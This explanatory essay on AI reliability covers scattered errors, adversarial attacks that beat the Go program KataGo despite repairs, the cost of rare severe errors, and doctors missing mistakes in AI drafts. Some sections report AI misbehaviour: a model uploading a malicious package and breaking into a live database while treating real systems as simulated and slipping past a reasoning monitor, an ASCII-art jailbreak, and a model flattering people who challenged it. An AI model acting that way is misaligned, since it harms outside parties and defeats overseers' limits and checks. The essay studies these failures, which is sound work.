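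More recent models may have improved faster. OpenAI's Sol models became much more consistent on Humanity's First Exam over three versions in 2026, but the exam's questions are short, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent would complete the same long job every time.

### Random or systematic?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues split models' errors into bias and variance, and found that the errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, but errors were also more scattered when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question. This suggests that much of the error in long attempts is random.

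This finding is compatible with GPT-5 never solving a third of METR's tasks, because an agent can fail the same task six times in six different ways. METR records only whether the agent succeeded, while Hägele and colleagues also consider how much its answers differ. Their measure also has the weakness that Graham and colleagues identified, since the share of scattered errors can rise simply because a model has stopped making the repeated ones.

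When an agent fails, its user needs to know whether another attempt would succeed. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, running GPT-5 several times and keeping any result that passed a test would have raised its success rate from about half to at most about two-thirds. The remaining third needed a better model, more information or a person.

Dividing a long task among several agents doesn't make their errors independent either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each succeed 90% of the time and a job needs both, it succeeds 81% of the time when their failures are independent, but 90% of the time when they always fail together. Failing together raises the success rate here, but it also makes one agent a poor check on the other.

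## Would fewer errors on average be enough to rely on a model?

A low average error rate isn't enough to rely on a model, because a few of the remaining errors may do most of the harm. The average is also a poor guide to how a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person, but researchers built a program that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs could beat the researchers' program.

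### Mistakes without the usual warning signs

Schneier and Sanders argue that safeguards against human error depend on knowing when to expect it. They cite casinos, which regularly rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too.

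Schneier and Sanders think models don't give these warnings, so a model's success on one part of a job is weak evidence that it will do well on the rest. A company that asks a model for business advice has to check that the model understands what makes a product profitable and that it won't "forget what money is".

One proposal is to train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalizing errors more heavily when people find them hard to understand. This could backfire, since a reviewer may overlook a plausible mistake more easily than a bizarre one. Another proposal is to ask a model the same question in several slightly different ways and combine the answers, which helps mainly with random errors.

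Later evidence contradicts the claim that model errors don't cluster. But the clusters often don't match any category people would think to check. Nobody who saw gpt-oss-20b handle other fractions correctly would have guessed that it had trouble with 2/7. The practical concern that errors come without warning signs therefore still applies.

### When a known fault can be guarded against

Giving risky inputs to a person or another program works well when someone can recognize those inputs before the model answers, and when that person or program can handle every version of the problem. A calculator, for example, handles every fraction, not just 2/7.

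Errors in counting objects in pictures are harder to guard against, because a model may fail on one picture and succeed on very similar ones. A company would have to give all such pictures to a person, including the many on which the model would have counted correctly.

Another option is to check the answers. The Dutch company AFAS had employees check each chatbot answer before sending it to a customer. *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Groningen helped speed this up with software that checks answers against the company's internal documents. This can work even if nobody knows what causes the errors, but the documents have to contain the relevant facts.

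All these safeguards are weaker against someone who is actively looking for inputs that the testers missed.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. When it searches with 4,096 visits per move, roughly the number of positions it examines, it is much stronger than the best human players.

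Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacking program still won 72% of 50 games.

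People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would be almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's estimates gave little warning. For most of a losing game, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Ordinary use hadn't revealed the fault either, although many enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with KataGo since 2019.

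### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wang and colleagues' first attacking program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. After they added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, the program lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacking program against the repaired KataGo, and it learned the ring strategy.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original ring attack soon stopped working, but a version of the attack that was trained further won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

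In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two more repairs. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attack and the attacking program then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The other was a different type of neural network, in case the original design had caused the problem. The table shows how often attacks trained against each repaired version won.

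| Repair | New attack's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game early | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, another attack | 42% | 65,536 |
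| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training the attack took less than 5% of the computing that went into the version it was attacking. The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to a completely different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

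People find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to defend against the rings it had practiced with, but not against rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that exploits this mistake.

### What carries over to language models

The Go results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose reliably to a simple strategy. They also show that correcting a system on known examples of a fault may not remove the fault. Both points probably apply to language models. A chatbot user can type anything, but a Go player has only a limited number of legal moves each turn, which is why Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be easier to defend than most uses of AI.

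The win rates don't carry over to language models. They measure how often KataGo loses to an opponent designed to beat it, and most people who give a model an invoice or a medical question aren't trying to make it fail. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may not share a weakness that comes from self-play. A company can also limit what it asks a model to do, while KataGo has to respond to every legal move.

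The comparison therefore matters most where someone would benefit from a model's mistake, such as when a model screens payments for fraud or reads email from strangers. Schneier and Sanders mention a group that got models to answer dangerous questions, including how to build a bomb, by writing them in ASCII art (words and pictures made of typed symbols), a trick no person would fall for.

The Go studies are more encouraging about faults that arise by accident. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing. Over their nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defense. If a company's inputs don't adapt to its safeguards, repairing a known fault can have lasting value.

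### When fewer errors do more harm

Even without an attacker, the system with fewer errors can be the more harmful one. To compare two systems, we can multiply the expected number of each kind of error by its cost and add up the results:

expected cost = number of tasks × Σ (probability of each kind of error × its cost)

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year. An employee gets 3% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £20 to correct. A model gets 1% wrong, but two of its mistakes send £50,000 to a fraudster.

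| | Employee | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors costing £20 | 300 | 98 |
| Errors costing £50,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Error rate | 3% | 1% |
| Expected cost per year | £6,000 | £101,960 |

The model makes a third as many errors as the employee but costs 17 times as much. If its overall error rate stayed the same, it would have to make fewer than about one serious error per 125,000 payments to be cheaper than the employee.

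An ordinary trial is too small to show that a model is cheaper than the employee. A model that makes one serious error per 50,000 payments would cost about £12,000 a year, twice as much as the employee, but it would have an 82% chance of completing a trial of 10,000 payments without a serious error. To be 95% confident that the model was cheaper, the company would need about 375,000 payments without a serious error.

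Limiting the damage is easier than measuring such a low rate. The company could require a person to approve every payment above £5,000, even if it didn't know what causes the model's serious errors. The same reasoning applies to people, and the model could be the better choice if the employee were the one who sometimes paid fraudsters.

### Rare errors on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models were instructed to find a secret piece of information in a fictional company's network. They were also told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

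In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize the signs, but interpreted them differently while pursuing its task.

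Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At one point in the incident, the stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the next step toward the attack about as often as before. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

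These incidents were rare mainly because the situation that led to them was rare, as with the clerk who gets every invoice dated 29 February wrong. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500, which would look negligible as an error rate. But when Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

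The recreated tests really were simulations, so these percentages may not apply to real systems. Anthropic also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safety filters are on.

Anthropic tested a proposed safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for reckless behavior. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to use stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented the incidents whatever the model believed.

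### Do people notice a model's mistakes?

Many organizations rely on a person to catch a model's errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested whether 20 primary care doctors would catch such errors. The doctors reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an error.

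According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately correct each error in the AI-drafted patient messages, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

This doesn't show that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones, because the doctors didn't review drafts by colleagues. People checking spreadsheets miss about 40% of errors too. But the test may have been easier than the task is in practice, because more than a fifth of the drafts had errors, and a doctor who finds mistakes that often has a reason to keep looking.

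Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) discusses a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors to show that checking also takes time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that researchers found employees in service work skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

A chatbot's conversational style can also discourage people from checking its answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people placed more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Challenging an answer may not help either. In a Harvard study cited by Axios, consultants tried to expose a model's mistakes, and the harder they pushed back, the more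 the model used flattery and other techniques to persuade them.

Warnings can improve people's judgment. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, readers who were warned about hallucinations judged false statements to be less accurate, but their view of true ones did not change significantly. General suspicion would be worse, because it would also lead people to reject correct answers. Verification tools can help too, but only if people use them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some people always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did.

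### A person, a model, or both?

A person working with a model can do better or worse than they would alone, depending largely on how good the model's advice is. Over four weeks, 67 people in an MIT Media Lab study judged whether news items were real or fake. According to MIT News, they were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week they had become less accurate without it.

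In five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received wrong AI advice were right only a third as often as those without it, and more than twice as confident, according to *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Because the advice was wrong, the experiments don't show how people would do with a model that is usually right.

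The study of doctors comes closest to comparing a model alone with a model whose drafts are reviewed by a person. Review removed about 25% to 35% of the errors that patients would otherwise have received, assuming the doctors didn't introduce new ones.

That assumption matters, because reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model has an error rate of e, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers but spoils a share s of its right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

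c × e > s × (1 − e)

For example, suppose that in 1,000 cases a person working alone would make 100 errors and a model would make 20. A reviewer corrects 60% of the model's errors, which leaves 8, but also makes 3% of its 980 right answers wrong, which adds about 29 errors.

| | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 |
| Model alone | 20 |
| Person reviewing the model | about 37 |

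The pair does much better than the person but worse than the model. A company that compared only the person with the pair would see a large improvement and might never discover that the review was adding errors. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4's accuracy similarly fell when it reviewed its own math answers.

Review becomes harder to justify by this measure as models improve. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce errors overall as long as they changed less than 15% of its right answers to wrong ones. At an error rate of 2%, the limit is about 1.2%.

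But a reviewer who adds errors can still reduce the harm. In the payments example, suppose a reviewer catches one of the model's two £50,000 errors, misses all its other errors, and introduces £20 errors into 3% of its correct payments. The number of errors rises from 100 to 396, but the expected cost falls from £101,960 to £57,900.
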